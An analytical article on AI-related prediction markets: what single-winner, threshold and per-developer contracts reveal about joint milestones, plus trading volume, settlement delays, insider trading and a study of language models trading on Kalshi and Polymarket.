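Dealers' quotes reveal little about how AI developers are linked, but people also trade many ordinary contracts on AI. These contracts take five main forms, and the form limits what prices can show about whether two developers, A and B, will both reach a milestone.

| Question | Can contracts on A and B both pay? | What the prices show about both succeeding |
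|---|---|---|
| Which company has the best model on a date? | No | Nothing |
| Which company has the second-best model? | No | Nothing |
| Which company is first to a threshold? | No | An upper limit, if "nobody" has a price too |
| Does any model reach a score? | There is one contract for everyone | An upper limit |
| Does each developer reach it? | Yes | A lower and an upper limit |

### Markets with a single winner

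Kalshi runs a market on which company will have the best AI on 31 December 2026. Traders had traded more than $8.72 million on it by 14 August, according to *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões sobre quem vai dominar* (2026), an article in the Brazilian sports newspaper Lance!. Anthropic stood at 66.2%, OpenAI at 14.5% and xAI at 9.4%. The market settles based on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

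Polymarket runs a similar market every month. Those from August 2025 to October 2026 traded about $202 million in total, based on figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). On 24 November 2026, traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of having the best model at the end of the month and Anthropic a 1.45% chance. By then, the November markets on Polymarket and Kalshi had traded about $1.95 million combined.

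Only one company can win, so these prices don't measure how close the others are. Google's 97% would make sense if its nearest rival were a hundred points behind, or if the rival were only a few points behind but had no new model due before the end of the month. Small gaps are common on this leaderboard. Google's three best models scored 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523 that day, and if the scores follow the usual Elo scale from chess, users would prefer the first to the second only about 52% of the time.

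Kalshi's market on the best coding model is a similar case. In late August 2026, Anthropic's contract cost nearly 60 cents. The company's best model scored 85.99 on LiveBench, a set of tests whose questions change regularly, and OpenAI's scored 83.94. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that all nine contracts pay nothing if a company without a contract comes first. A panel of eight experts gave that a 9.5% chance. If they were right, fair prices for the nine contracts would add up to 90.5 cents.

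Kalshi's monthly markets list individual models instead of companies, which leaves out even more possible winners. In July, September and October 2026, every listed contract settled No because the winning model wasn't on the list. DeFi Rate warns against adding up the Claude contracts to get Anthropic's chance of winning. The total is still a useful minimum, because it gives the chance that one of the listed Claude models wins.

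A series of "best" markets cannot show how likely the lead is to change hands, either. PredictMarketCap's *AI race prediction markets* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Anthropic had a 57% chance on Polymarket of leading at the end of June and a 48% chance on Kalshi of leading at the end of December. Given those prices, the chance that Anthropic would lead in June but not in December could be anywhere from 9% to 52%.

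The June prices for Anthropic (56.7%), OpenAI (28%), Google (26.5%) and xAI (5.2%) also totaled 116%, though at most one developer could win. Scaling the four prices to total 100% would cut Anthropic's chance to 49%. Using displayed prices in a calculation about several developers is likely to introduce errors of this size.

A "second best" market is less of a joint question than it sounds, because the question ranks models and one company can own the top two. Google won both "best" and "second best" for December 2025. Polymarket's "second best" market for that month traded $2.0 million, according to Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December*, a page on a site that collects markets from several exchanges. In the January version, the winner is the company that owns the model with the second-highest score, according to the rules in Polymarket's *Which company has the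 #2 AI model end of January?*. That market had traded $41,979 and had xAI at 71%.

The two kinds of market can be combined to bound the probability of a particular order of finish, though they still only give information about rank. If A has a 70% chance of being best and B has a 71% chance of being second, there is at least a 41% chance that both happen.

Markets on which developer will do something first also give only the order. Kalshi ran one on whether Anthropic or OpenAI would list its shares first. Lance! reports that OpenAI was at 84% in May 2026, but by 14 August Anthropic was at 90% and OpenAI at 13%, with over $330,000 traded. The odds reversed after Anthropic moved ahead with its paperwork.

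Polymarket also has a market on which company will be the first to score 1,550 on LM Arena in 2026. Under the rules given in Accrue's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?*, the winner is one named company, "Other" or "None in 2026". An earlier market used a threshold of 1,500. Its contract on Anthropic alone drew $236,000 from 249 traders, according to Struct's *Will Anthropic be the first company to have an AI model hit*, a page on a site that tracks Polymarket trades.

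The "None" contract makes this kind of market slightly more informative. Suppose it trades at 74 cents, A at 15, B at 8 and "Other" at 3. These prices imply a 26% chance that at least one developer reaches the threshold, so the chance that A and B both reach it is at most 26%. It could also be zero, because the contracts depend only on which developer gets there first.

A tie is the closest these markets come to a joint success, but their rules usually don't count it as one. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* records that Polymarket's year-end market awards an exact tie to the company that comes first alphabetically. Kalshi's older rule settled both contracts at No if two companies tied, according to text that a user copied into Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*. Under either rule, prices would not show that two developers had tied.

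### Whether any model reaches a score

Polymarket's contracts on the top LM Arena score depend on the highest score from any developer. In early June 2026, the contract for a score of at least 1,550 by the end of the year was at 26.5%, and the one for at least 1,600 was at 13%, according to Accrue's *Chatbot Arena how high will AI score by December 31*. The contract for 1,500 had already resolved to Yes. Trading across all five contracts totaled $95,000, but only $38 of that came in the previous day. The top score on 24 November was 11 points short of 1,550.

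Several developers can all reach 1,550 only if at least one does, so the 26.5% price is an upper limit on the probability of every joint event at that threshold, such as "Google and OpenAI both reach 1,550". It sets no lower limit, because a single developer could account for the whole 26.5%.

These contracts give one exact conditional probability. A model that reaches 1,600 has also passed 1,550, so the chance of 1,600 given 1,550 is 13% divided by 26.5%, or 49%. Traders apparently thought that if any model reached 1,550 by the end of the year, it was about an even bet that one would reach 1,600 as well. Dividing the prices for two different developers in this way would be meaningless, because one developer's success does not imply the other's.

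An "any" contract would be far more useful if it covered only two developers who also had their own contracts:

P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B)

If developer A is at 60%, developer B is at 50% and a contract on either succeeding is at 74%, the chance that both succeed is 36%. An exchange could publish this joint probability without listing a combination contract. The LM Arena contracts can't be used this way because they pay out on whichever company owns the winning model, even if nobody has listed that company.

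### Separate contracts for each developer

Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* (2026) has a contract for each of 14 companies. More than one company can win, and a tie for first place is enough for Yes. Robinhood's 2025 version, *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, paid only for sole first place. In mid-May 2026, Polymarket's market had Google at 77%, OpenAI at 41% and xAI at 21%. It left out Anthropic, which already led the leaderboard.

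Google and OpenAI could both take first place at different times before the deadline. The Fréchet bounds put the chance that both do between 18% and 41%, and it would be 32% if the two events were independent. The true figure could be higher or lower than 32%. If Google takes the lead, OpenAI has a higher score to beat, which would lower the joint probability. But in some years there are many releases and the lead changes often, which would raise it.

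Adding up the prices gives the expected number of companies that will succeed, whether or not their chances are correlated. The 14 prices add up to 250%, which implied an expected 2.5 companies besides Anthropic leading the leaderboard by the end of December. Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 139 percentage points of this, and 11 companies priced at 7% to 15% each, including Mistral, Baidu and Amazon, accounted for the other 111.

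That is hard to believe, since only Google and Anthropic won any of Polymarket's monthly markets from August 2025 to October 2026. The likelier explanation is that low-priced contracts tend to be overpriced and hardly anyone was trading these. Nobody had traded Alibaba's contract, which was priced at 9%. Trading in the whole market totaled $14,200. Polymarket's "best" market for May alone drew $11.9 million, over 800 times as much, though it provides less information about several developers at once.

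Contracts on product releases attract more money than that, but they rarely match across developers. On 14 August 2026, Kalshi prices implied a 17% chance that Anthropic would release its restricted Mythos model to the public before 2027, with about $1.9 million traded, and a 27% chance that Google would release Gemini 3.5 Pro by the end of August, with almost $490,000 traded (Lance! reported both prices). Those prices put the chance of both releases between 0% and 17%, but few people need that figure because the models and deadlines are unrelated.

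For any two contracts, the width of the range of possible joint probabilities is the smallest of P(A), P(B), 1 − P(A) and 1 − P(B). Separate contracts are therefore good enough to estimate the joint probability when one event is nearly certain. For example, on 4 November 2026, the contract on Anthropic not listing its shares by the end of 2027 was at about 2% in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*. If OpenAI had, say, a 70% chance of listing by then, the chance of both listing would be between 68% and 70%, so a joint market could not add much.

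Traders in AI markets bet on these company events as well as on capabilities. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reports that one Polymarket contract on the timing of Anthropic's listing had drawn $6 million by 28 October. Most capability milestones are much less certain than a share listing, so the range for them stays wide.

### Four developers announcing AGI

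On 7 March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* had four separate play-money contracts on whether a developer would officially claim before 2027 to have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. The contracts for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were each at 12%.

The chance that at least one of the four developers makes the claim could be anywhere from 12% to 48%. It is 12% if either all four announce or none does, and 48%, the sum of the four prices, if one announcement would rule out the other three. If the four are independent, it is 1 − 0.88⁴, or 40%, because each has an 88% chance of making no claim.

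The chance that all four developers make the claim is between 0% and 12%. If the announcements were independent, it would be 0.12⁴, or about 0.02%. The chance that at least two make the claim is at most 24%, because four prices of 12% imply an expected 0.48 announcements, which would produce a pair 24% of the time if announcements always came in pairs.

Independence is a poor assumption for events like these. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a breakthrough or a wave of hype gives each developer a 40% chance of claiming AGI that year, and that otherwise each has a 5% chance. Each developer's overall chance is still 12% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%), so the four prices would be the same as under independence.

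| Announcements before 2027 | Lowest possible | Independent | Shared wave | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 12% | 40% | 32% | 48% |
| At least two | 0% | 7% | 12% | 24% |
| All four | 0% | 0.02% | 0.5% | 12% |

The shared wave makes at least one announcement a little less likely than it would be if the developers' announcements were independent, but it makes four announcements about 25 times as likely. Assuming independence therefore causes the largest error for events in which all the developers announce together.

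A contract on whether any of the four developers makes the claim would narrow these ranges. If it traded at 32%, subtracting that from the 48% total would leave 16%, or an expected 0.16 announcements after the first. If at least two developers make the claim, there are one, two or three announcements after the first, so the chance of at least two would be between about 5% (16% divided by three) and 16%, instead of between 0% and 24%.

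All this assumes the 12% price is reliable, but only six people had traded on the page. Three days later it had ten traders, and the four prices ranged from 10% to 12%. By 9 May it had 11 traders, with Google DeepMind at 12% and the other three at 14%. Real-money prices were similar, though. The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket prices implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year.

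In February 2026, a busier Manifold market, *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, had 302 traders, and its price implied a 5% chance that somebody would create AGI and publicly announce it before 2027. But the four separate contracts implied at least a 12% chance of an announcement. If both were right, there was at least a 7% chance that one of the four developers would claim AGI without having built anything that met the busier market's criteria.

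This is quite possible, because the four contracts let each developer use its own definition. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the same point about an OpenAI contract. A company might announce AGI to promote its products, so even a correct price would probably overstate the chance of real AGI. Developers' announcements may also be more closely linked than their models' abilities. Once one company claims AGI, its rivals have a commercial reason to claim it too, whatever their models can do. But rivals might instead prefer to dispute the claim, which would weaken the link.

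### Questions about several developers together

Some traded questions are truly joint. One on the same Manifold page resolves Yes if at least three of the four developers release public "multi-LLM agentic reasoning models" before 2027, meaning systems in which several language models work on a problem together. It was at 45% on 9 May 2026 and cannot resolve No until the end of the year. The page's seven questions had 11 traders in total.

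This became a joint question almost by accident. A user asked whether systems like xAI's Grok 4.2, which has four cooperating agents, would become "more and more common". An AI program that manages the page turned this vague idea into a count of developers, which is a natural way to define "common".

A price of 45% puts bounds on the average developer's chance of success, even though the developers have no contracts of their own. If at least three of the four succeed 45% of the time, the expected number of successes is at least 1.35, so the average chance is at least 34%. The average is highest, at 72%, if all four succeed 45% of the time and exactly two succeed the rest of the time. If the four were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need about a 59% chance.

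But the price can't show how closely the developers are linked. It would be the same if each of the four had an independent 59% chance, or if each had a 45% chance and they always succeeded or failed together. Distinguishing these cases would require separate Manifold contracts on each developer releasing such a system. The AGI contracts have the opposite problem, with four individual prices and no joint one.

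It is also not entirely clear what the 45% refers to. If Grok 4.2 already counted when traders set the price, xAI had met the condition, and the 45% was the chance that at least two of the other three developers would too. If their outcomes were independent, each of the three would need a 47% chance rather than 59%.

Other questions combine conditions that a single developer can meet. Manifold's *Will AI be officially recognized as 'AGI' (Artificial General Intelligence)* pays if a major developer announces AGI before 2028 and independent experts generally agree. It was at 12%, with 15 traders, but the price doesn't indicate whether a second developer would be close behind. Another Manifold market, on which developer will claim AGI first, can have only one winner. It had 20 traders, according to Accrue's *Eccentricity*, a list of one user's markets.

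### How accurate AI markets have been

The large Kalshi study by Bürgi and colleagues ended in April 2025, before any of the monthly results that DeFi Rate lists. Those results give a rough idea of how hard the "best" question is. Google won on Polymarket every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won from February to September, and Google won again in October. The previous month's winner won again in 12 of 14 months. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI and always gave the previous month's winner an 86% chance would have been calibrated over this period.

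A market is useful only if it does better than that, particularly when the lead is about to change. A few Polymarket prices survive in old news reports and can be checked. In late 2025, Google was the favourite to lead at the end of both March and June 2026, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets: Google to win 2026 AI race*. In March, PredictMarketCap recorded prices for the same two months. 吳 (2026) reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* that on 13 October Google was priced at 70% to win that month.

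| Date of price | Month to forecast | Favourite | Winner | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | March 2026 | Google, 74% | Anthropic | 0.55 |
| Late 2025 | June 2026 | Google, 65% | Anthropic | 0.42 |
| March 2026 | March 2026 | Anthropic, 97% | Anthropic | 0.001 |
| March 2026 | June 2026 | Anthropic, 57% | Anthropic | 0.19 |
| 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | Google, 70% | Google | 0.09 |

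The average Brier score is 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. The two prices from within the month did well, and the three from further ahead did badly. Five prices are far too few to measure calibration, and these are not independent, because both of the bad misses came from the same event, Anthropic overtaking Google in February. Journalists also tend to report prices when there is a clear favourite, which makes the sample even less typical.

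The October price is the most encouraging. Anthropic had won eight months in a row, so predicting another win for it would have been wrong, while Polymarket's traders favoured Google by 70% to 23%. But they may simply have checked the public leaderboard before trading. Predicting in September that Google would take the lead would have been much more impressive.

Kalshi's year-end market will be another test of prices set months in advance. On 14 August, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were priced at a combined 90%, leaving about 10% for all other companies, including Google. By 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped the leaderboard. If a Google model still leads on 31 December, such prices will again have failed to predict a change of leader.

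## Thin trading and long waits for settlement

The AI markets that reveal most about several developers at once attract the least money. Distant deadlines also discourage traders, who have to leave their money on the exchange until a contract settles.

### How thin trading damages a price

Suppose the best bid for a contract is 45 cents and the best ask is 55, so the site displays the midpoint, 50%. News then raises the true chance from 50% to 54%. Nobody who believes 54% will pay 55 cents, so the display stays at 50% until someone posts a new bid or ask. Whoever does that risks trading with someone who knows more. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), a study of Polymarket's order book, finds that spreads are wider, relative to price, on contracts that are unlikely to pay. Most contracts on combinations of milestones are unlikely to pay.

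A small trade can also move the price a long way in a thin market. If only 40 contracts are on offer at 55 cents and the next offer is at 65, one person can buy all 40 for $22 and lift the displayed price to 55%, even if they know nothing about the question. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes an experiment in which randomly placed trades on Manifold moved prices for weeks, and moved them further in markets with fewer traders and less volume. It also cites evidence that attempts at manipulation can make prices more accurate, because they attract informed traders who profit by correcting them. But this only happens if those traders notice the market and think it worth their time.

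When few contracts are available, researching whether the price is right often isn't worth a trader's time. A trader who spends two days working out that a contract is 10 cents too cheap can expect to earn $4 if 40 contracts are available, and $4,000 if 40,000 are.

### Volume and accuracy

Asterisk (2026) states flatly that theory and practice both show that more bettors make markets more accurate. Recent studies mostly agree, with complications.

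Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le measured how far prices were squeezed towards 50%, using a slope that equals 1 when there is no squeezing. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before closing. If there is no other bias, a slope of 1.32 means that contracts priced at 80 cents win about 86% of the time and those at 20 cents about 14%.

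Le's six subject categories do not include AI, so the figures may not apply to AI markets. The median Kalshi contract had only 47 trades, and Le left out markets with fewer than 10, the ones most like a contract on two AI developers. Bigger trades did not mean better prices either. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, although the pattern was much less certain on Polymarket.

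An undergraduate thesis by Smole (2026), *Trading Volume and Forecast Accuracy in Kalshi Prediction Markets*, compared two ways of counting volume. At a given distance from expiry, markets with more trading so far were more accurate, and low-volume markets were much worse calibrated at long horizons. But markets that ended with a higher total volume were less accurate. A likely reason is that surprises attract trading. If developer A unexpectedly cancels a model, thousands of people may trade that day, which adds volume to a market whose earlier prices were wrong. Total volume at closing is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the price was months earlier.

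Comparisons between exchanges are even harder to interpret. DL News reports that a Vanderbilt University study of every political market on Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket in the last five weeks of the 2024 US election found the largest exchange to be the least accurate. A Kalshi spokesman said the method "completely misunderstands prediction markets". Traders can also fake volume by trading with themselves or with accomplices, which is called wash trading. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of all trading in Polymarket's history looks like wash trading.

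Who trades probably matters more than how much. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) sorted traders in Kalshi's election markets by their number of trades:

| Trades made | Share of users | Share of dollar volume | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
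| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The price can be accurate even though most participants lose money, because the few who do most of the trading are right more often. A market too small to interest those few would have only the other 99.8% of participants.

Busy AI markets tend to have short deadlines and a familiar subject. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week. But Polymarket's 648 technology markets together had only $24.1 million in trading, less than 0.5% of the exchange's total, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume*.

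People also tend to bet late. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), an August report on betting on the US midterms, notes that by the same stage of the 2024 election cycle, people had placed only 8% of the money they would eventually bet. If AI markets follow that pattern, a contract on a 2030 milestone will have its best prices in late 2030, when few people still need a forecast.

### Dividing traders among combinations

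The 14 companies in Polymarket's market on number-one models form 91 pairs. If the exchange listed every pair alongside the 14 single contracts, and the market's $14,200 of trading were spread evenly over all 105 contracts, each would get about $135. With three deadlines instead of one, each would get about $45.

Splitting trading across many pairs also reduces the reward for research. A trader who learns that chips will be scarce has reason to sell almost every pair. To use that knowledge fully, they would have to trade in 91 order books, pay the spread in each and accept whatever small quantity is on offer. They will more likely trade one or two single contracts instead. Even on sport, two-leg combinations on Kalshi have an average spread of 24 cents. An LMSR market maker avoids the problem by pricing every combination from one subsidy, but neither exchange uses such a market maker.

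### The cost of waiting

A contract with a 70% chance of paying $1 in four years is worth less than 70 cents today to anyone who could earn interest on the money elsewhere. At 5% interest, $1 in four years is worth 82 cents today, so the contract is worth about 58 cents. Someone who reads that price as a 58% chance will underestimate the event's probability by 12 percentage points.

But the No contract loses value too. Its 30% chance of paying $1 is worth about 25 cents today. Yes and No together are worth only 82 cents, but their buyers must pay a total of $1. Someone who thinks Yes has a 70% chance will therefore buy Yes only below 58 cents, and will buy No only if Yes costs more than 75 cents. If the price of Yes is between the two, they will keep their money in the bank.

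| True chance | Prices nobody corrects, one-year wait | Prices nobody corrects, four-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 to 14.3 cents | 8.2 to 26.0 cents |
| 30% | 28.6 to 33.3 cents | 24.7 to 42.4 cents |
| 50% | 47.6 to 52.4 cents | 41.1 to 58.9 cents |
| 70% | 66.7 to 71.4 cents | 57.6 to 75.3 cents |
| 95% | 90.5 to 95.2 cents | 78.2 to 95.9 cents |

These ranges assume that everyone agrees on the true chance and holds the contract to the end. A trader who expects others to correct the price sooner can plan to sell early, though in a thin market that means paying the spread.

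Each range extends further towards 50% than away from it. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, attributes this to the money each side has to commit. If a contract is worth 20 cents and trades at 18, a buyer expects to earn 2 cents on 18, or 11%. If it trades at 22, someone betting against it expects to earn 2 cents on 78, or 2.6%. Few people will lock up money for years to earn 2.6%, so low-priced contracts tend to stay overpriced. This particularly affects contracts on joint events. If two AI milestones have a 10% chance of both happening, a contract on the pair could trade at 25 cents for years without anyone gaining much by betting against it.

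Waiting also weakens the Fréchet bounds. With A at 60 cents and B at 50, traders can use riskless trades to keep the combination between 10 and 50 cents if settlement is soon. With a four-year wait and 5% interest, a set of contracts that is certain to pay $1 is worth buying only below 82 cents. B and No on the combination together cost less than that only when the combination trades above about 68 cents, so the upper limit rises from 50 to 68. The lower limit disappears because enforcing it requires buying the combination, No on A and No on B, and the two No contracts alone cost 90 cents.

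There is good evidence that such delays stop traders from correcting prices. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) studied Polymarket questions with several possible answers but only one correct one. Polymarket lets traders immediately convert a set of No contracts into cash and Yes contracts, but not the reverse. In sampled hours from April and May 2026, they found 2,098 episodes of profitable mispricing on the side without a conversion and 36 on the side with one. In trading records up to the end of 2025 and a smaller, older sample, traders made an estimated $1.086 million through conversions and $32,283 by buying complete sets and waiting for settlement.

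### Measured discounts and remedies

For months in 2025, a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year cost about 96 cents. A buyer at that price earned about 4.2% for waiting most of a year. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) uses this example to show how a near-certain contract can trade below $1.

Gebele and Matthes then looked for the same discount across Polymarket, in contracts where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. In 154,298 daily prices from 4,273 markets, these contracts won more often than their prices implied, and the gap grew by 1.7 percentage points for every extra 100 days to settlement. To separate the discount from doubt about the outcome, they took the highest prices at each distance from settlement, since those contracts should be the most certain. The discount averaged 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9%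 a year, depending on how strictly they defined "highest". Correcting for it removed 48%, 60% or 88% of the growth in the gap.

The true discount for waiting may be smaller, because Gebele and Matthes excluded markets that later reversed sharply. Traders could not have known in advance which markets those would be, so part of the apparent discount may have compensated them for that risk. The correction also did little for overall accuracy, since distant prices are poor forecasts mainly because the future is uncertain. More than 180 days from settlement, it cut the calibration error by 20% but the Brier score by only 0.6%, from 0.1070 to 0.1063.

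The simplest remedy is to pay interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024, and Polymarket introduced a 4% rate on selected long-running markets in September 2025. If traders could earn 5% elsewhere, a 4% rate would narrow the four-year ranges in the table from about 18 cents to about 4 cents.

No market has run long enough to test the effect over several years, so Maresca simulated one with language models as traders. In each of the 400 sessions, the true chance of the event was either 5% or 95%. Maresca told the models that settlement would come in either four days or two years, and that they could invest elsewhere.

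| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price error | 2.0 cents | 2.8 cents | 2.1 cents |
| Share of wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Spread | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added only 0.7 cents to the error. A theoretical model that Maresca adapted had predicted about 6 cents, and an earlier study of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points in contracts with more than 100 days to run. Maresca suggests that the literature may overstate the problem. However, the simulated traders had equally good information in every session and didn't need their money for anything else while they waited. The fall in participation and its recovery when the market paid interest are more convincing than the small change in error.

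Interest might also draw money away from trades that correct prices. Gebele and Matthes point out that a trader can collect Polymarket's 4% without risk by holding both Yes and No, though they have not clearly seen money diverted this way.

Conversion could help joint questions more directly. An exchange could list "both succeed", "only A", "only B" and "neither" as four answers to one question. Suppose Yes shares in these answers trade at 36, 24, 14 and 26 cents. A trader who buys No on "only A" and No on "only B" pays $1.62. Under Polymarket's rule for such questions, the trader could immediately convert the pair into $1 in cash plus Yes on "both" and Yes on "neither". That would leave 62 cents tied up until settlement. The price of "both" would be the joint probability, although four order books would need traders instead of one.

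### Money after transformative AI

Paying interest does not solve the problem that transformative AI might change what a dollar is worth to the person who wins it. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An extra dollar matters less if AI makes everyone rich, and winners can't collect if AI kills everyone.

Let p be the chance of the event, and let m be the value of a dollar if it happens, relative to a dollar if it does not. Ignoring interest, a trader making a small bet is indifferent between Yes and No when the price is

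p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

If an event has a 30% chance and dollars would be worth a quarter as much after it, the price is just under 10 cents. If dollars would become worthless, the price is zero however likely the event is. The bias can also go the other way. Someone who expects AI to take their job may want money most in the world where AI succeeds. If dollars would be worth twice as much to them there (m = 2), the price at the same 30% chance is 46 cents.

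For most milestones, m should be close to 1, because a benchmark score does not change what money can buy. The problem grows with the size of the event, and four developers all building AGI is a larger event than one building it. The joint price might then fall further below the true probability than the prices for each developer alone, which would make the developers look less closely linked than they are.

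Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023 to read expectations from long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to die. Either way, borrowers must offer more to attract savings. In the textbook version of the argument, the real rate is roughly

impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

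With impatience of 1%, an aversion of 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%, and a 10% yearly risk of extinction would add about 10 points to either figure. Real rates in early 2023 were far below these levels, and the three economists concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

The method's great advantage over an event contract is that someone who expects AI to end the world in 2035 can profit before then, by borrowing now at a low rate and spending the money. Bond markets are also far deeper than any prediction market.

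In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under a simple model of consumption and saving, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. AI optimists would expect the opposite after a successful release.

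Both results depend on debatable assumptions. Central banks, government debt and ageing populations all move long-term rates, and there have been few major releases to average over. If the gains from AI go mostly to a small group, ordinary savers may expect no extra income and save more out of fear for their jobs, which lowers rates. Borrowing to build data centres raises rates, even if the investment turns out to be a mistake. Investors could also be wrong, since a few better-informed people can't easily move a market that size. Even a perfect reading of interest rates would give one number for the whole economy, which couldn't show whether one developer or five had succeeded.

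### Trading by developers' employees

A developer's staff may know months in advance when a model will be released. OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential information on prediction markets including Polymarket, according to a staff message from its applications chief, Fidji Simo. WIRED first reported the firing. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the company's rule against staff using such information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

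There may be other cases. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, a summary of the same story, reports that the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. The firm based this on the account's age and history and the size of the bet, so some of the positions may have been lucky bets by new users.

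Elsewhere the consequences have gone further than dismissal. *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026, alleging that he used company information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket from bets on search trends. Kalshi suspended a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast for two years and fined him $20,000, five times the roughly $4,000 he had traded, according to Fortune (2026). Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Kalshi and Polymarket previously courted people with inside information because their bets serve as a "signal".

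Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for anyone who only wants to read the price. That is true of a single trade, but over time insiders can drive other traders away. Take a contract with a 50% chance and a dealer who can't tell customers apart. If one customer in ten already knows the answer, the dealer has to bid 45 cents and ask 55 to break even. If four in ten know, the quotes have to be 30 and 70. Wider spreads drive away customers without inside information, so insiders make up a larger share of those who remain, and the dealer may stop quoting altogether. A thin market may not survive a few insiders, though a busy one, such as a market on next month's best model, can absorb them.

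Combinations are more exposed to insider trading than single contracts. An employee of either company could know that A and B won't both succeed, while knowing that they will takes secrets from both companies. A dealer who bids for a combination covering four developers could lose to staff at any of the four, so the dealer would probably bid low.

The gain in accuracy is also smallest for distant milestones. An engineer may know that a release has slipped from June to August, but nobody at any developer knows in 2026 whether their company will reach a given capability in 2029. Employees can also affect the outcome, so a manager who holds No on a June release could profit by arranging a delay.

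### AI systems as traders

Few people will do research to earn a few dollars in a thin market, but AI systems can do it cheaply. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes, but all six lost money.

| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Return on Kalshi, 57 days | Return on Polymarket, from 9 February |
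|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | 424 | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 0% (no trades) |

On Kalshi, the models chose from a fixed list of 29 groups of markets, and between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were on the weather. Only two groups concerned AI or technology companies, so the results are weak evidence of how well these models forecast AI milestones. The results also don't show that the forecasts were bad, since a trader who agrees exactly with the market still loses the spread and fees on every trade.

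Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the models lost less on Polymarket, where they could search for their own markets, with an average return of −1.1% compared with −22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks. The gap appears narrower in the paper's own account values. The average Kalshi account was down 13.8% on 14 February and 24% on 9 March, a fall of about 12% between those dates. The models also traded less on Polymarket, which can itself reduce losses.

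Newer models traded for only three days, with simulated money. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% from five trades, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.1% and GLM-5 lost 4.1%. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. Three days is too short to separate skill from luck. Simulated orders also always found a counterparty, but the exchange often refused the first group's orders because nobody was on the other side, and an AI system's research is no use to a market when the system has nobody to trade with.

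Simpler programs have trouble beating a busy market too. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* describes one that used 43 measures of trading activity to predict 15-minute bitcoin contracts on Polymarket and did slightly worse than the market's prices.

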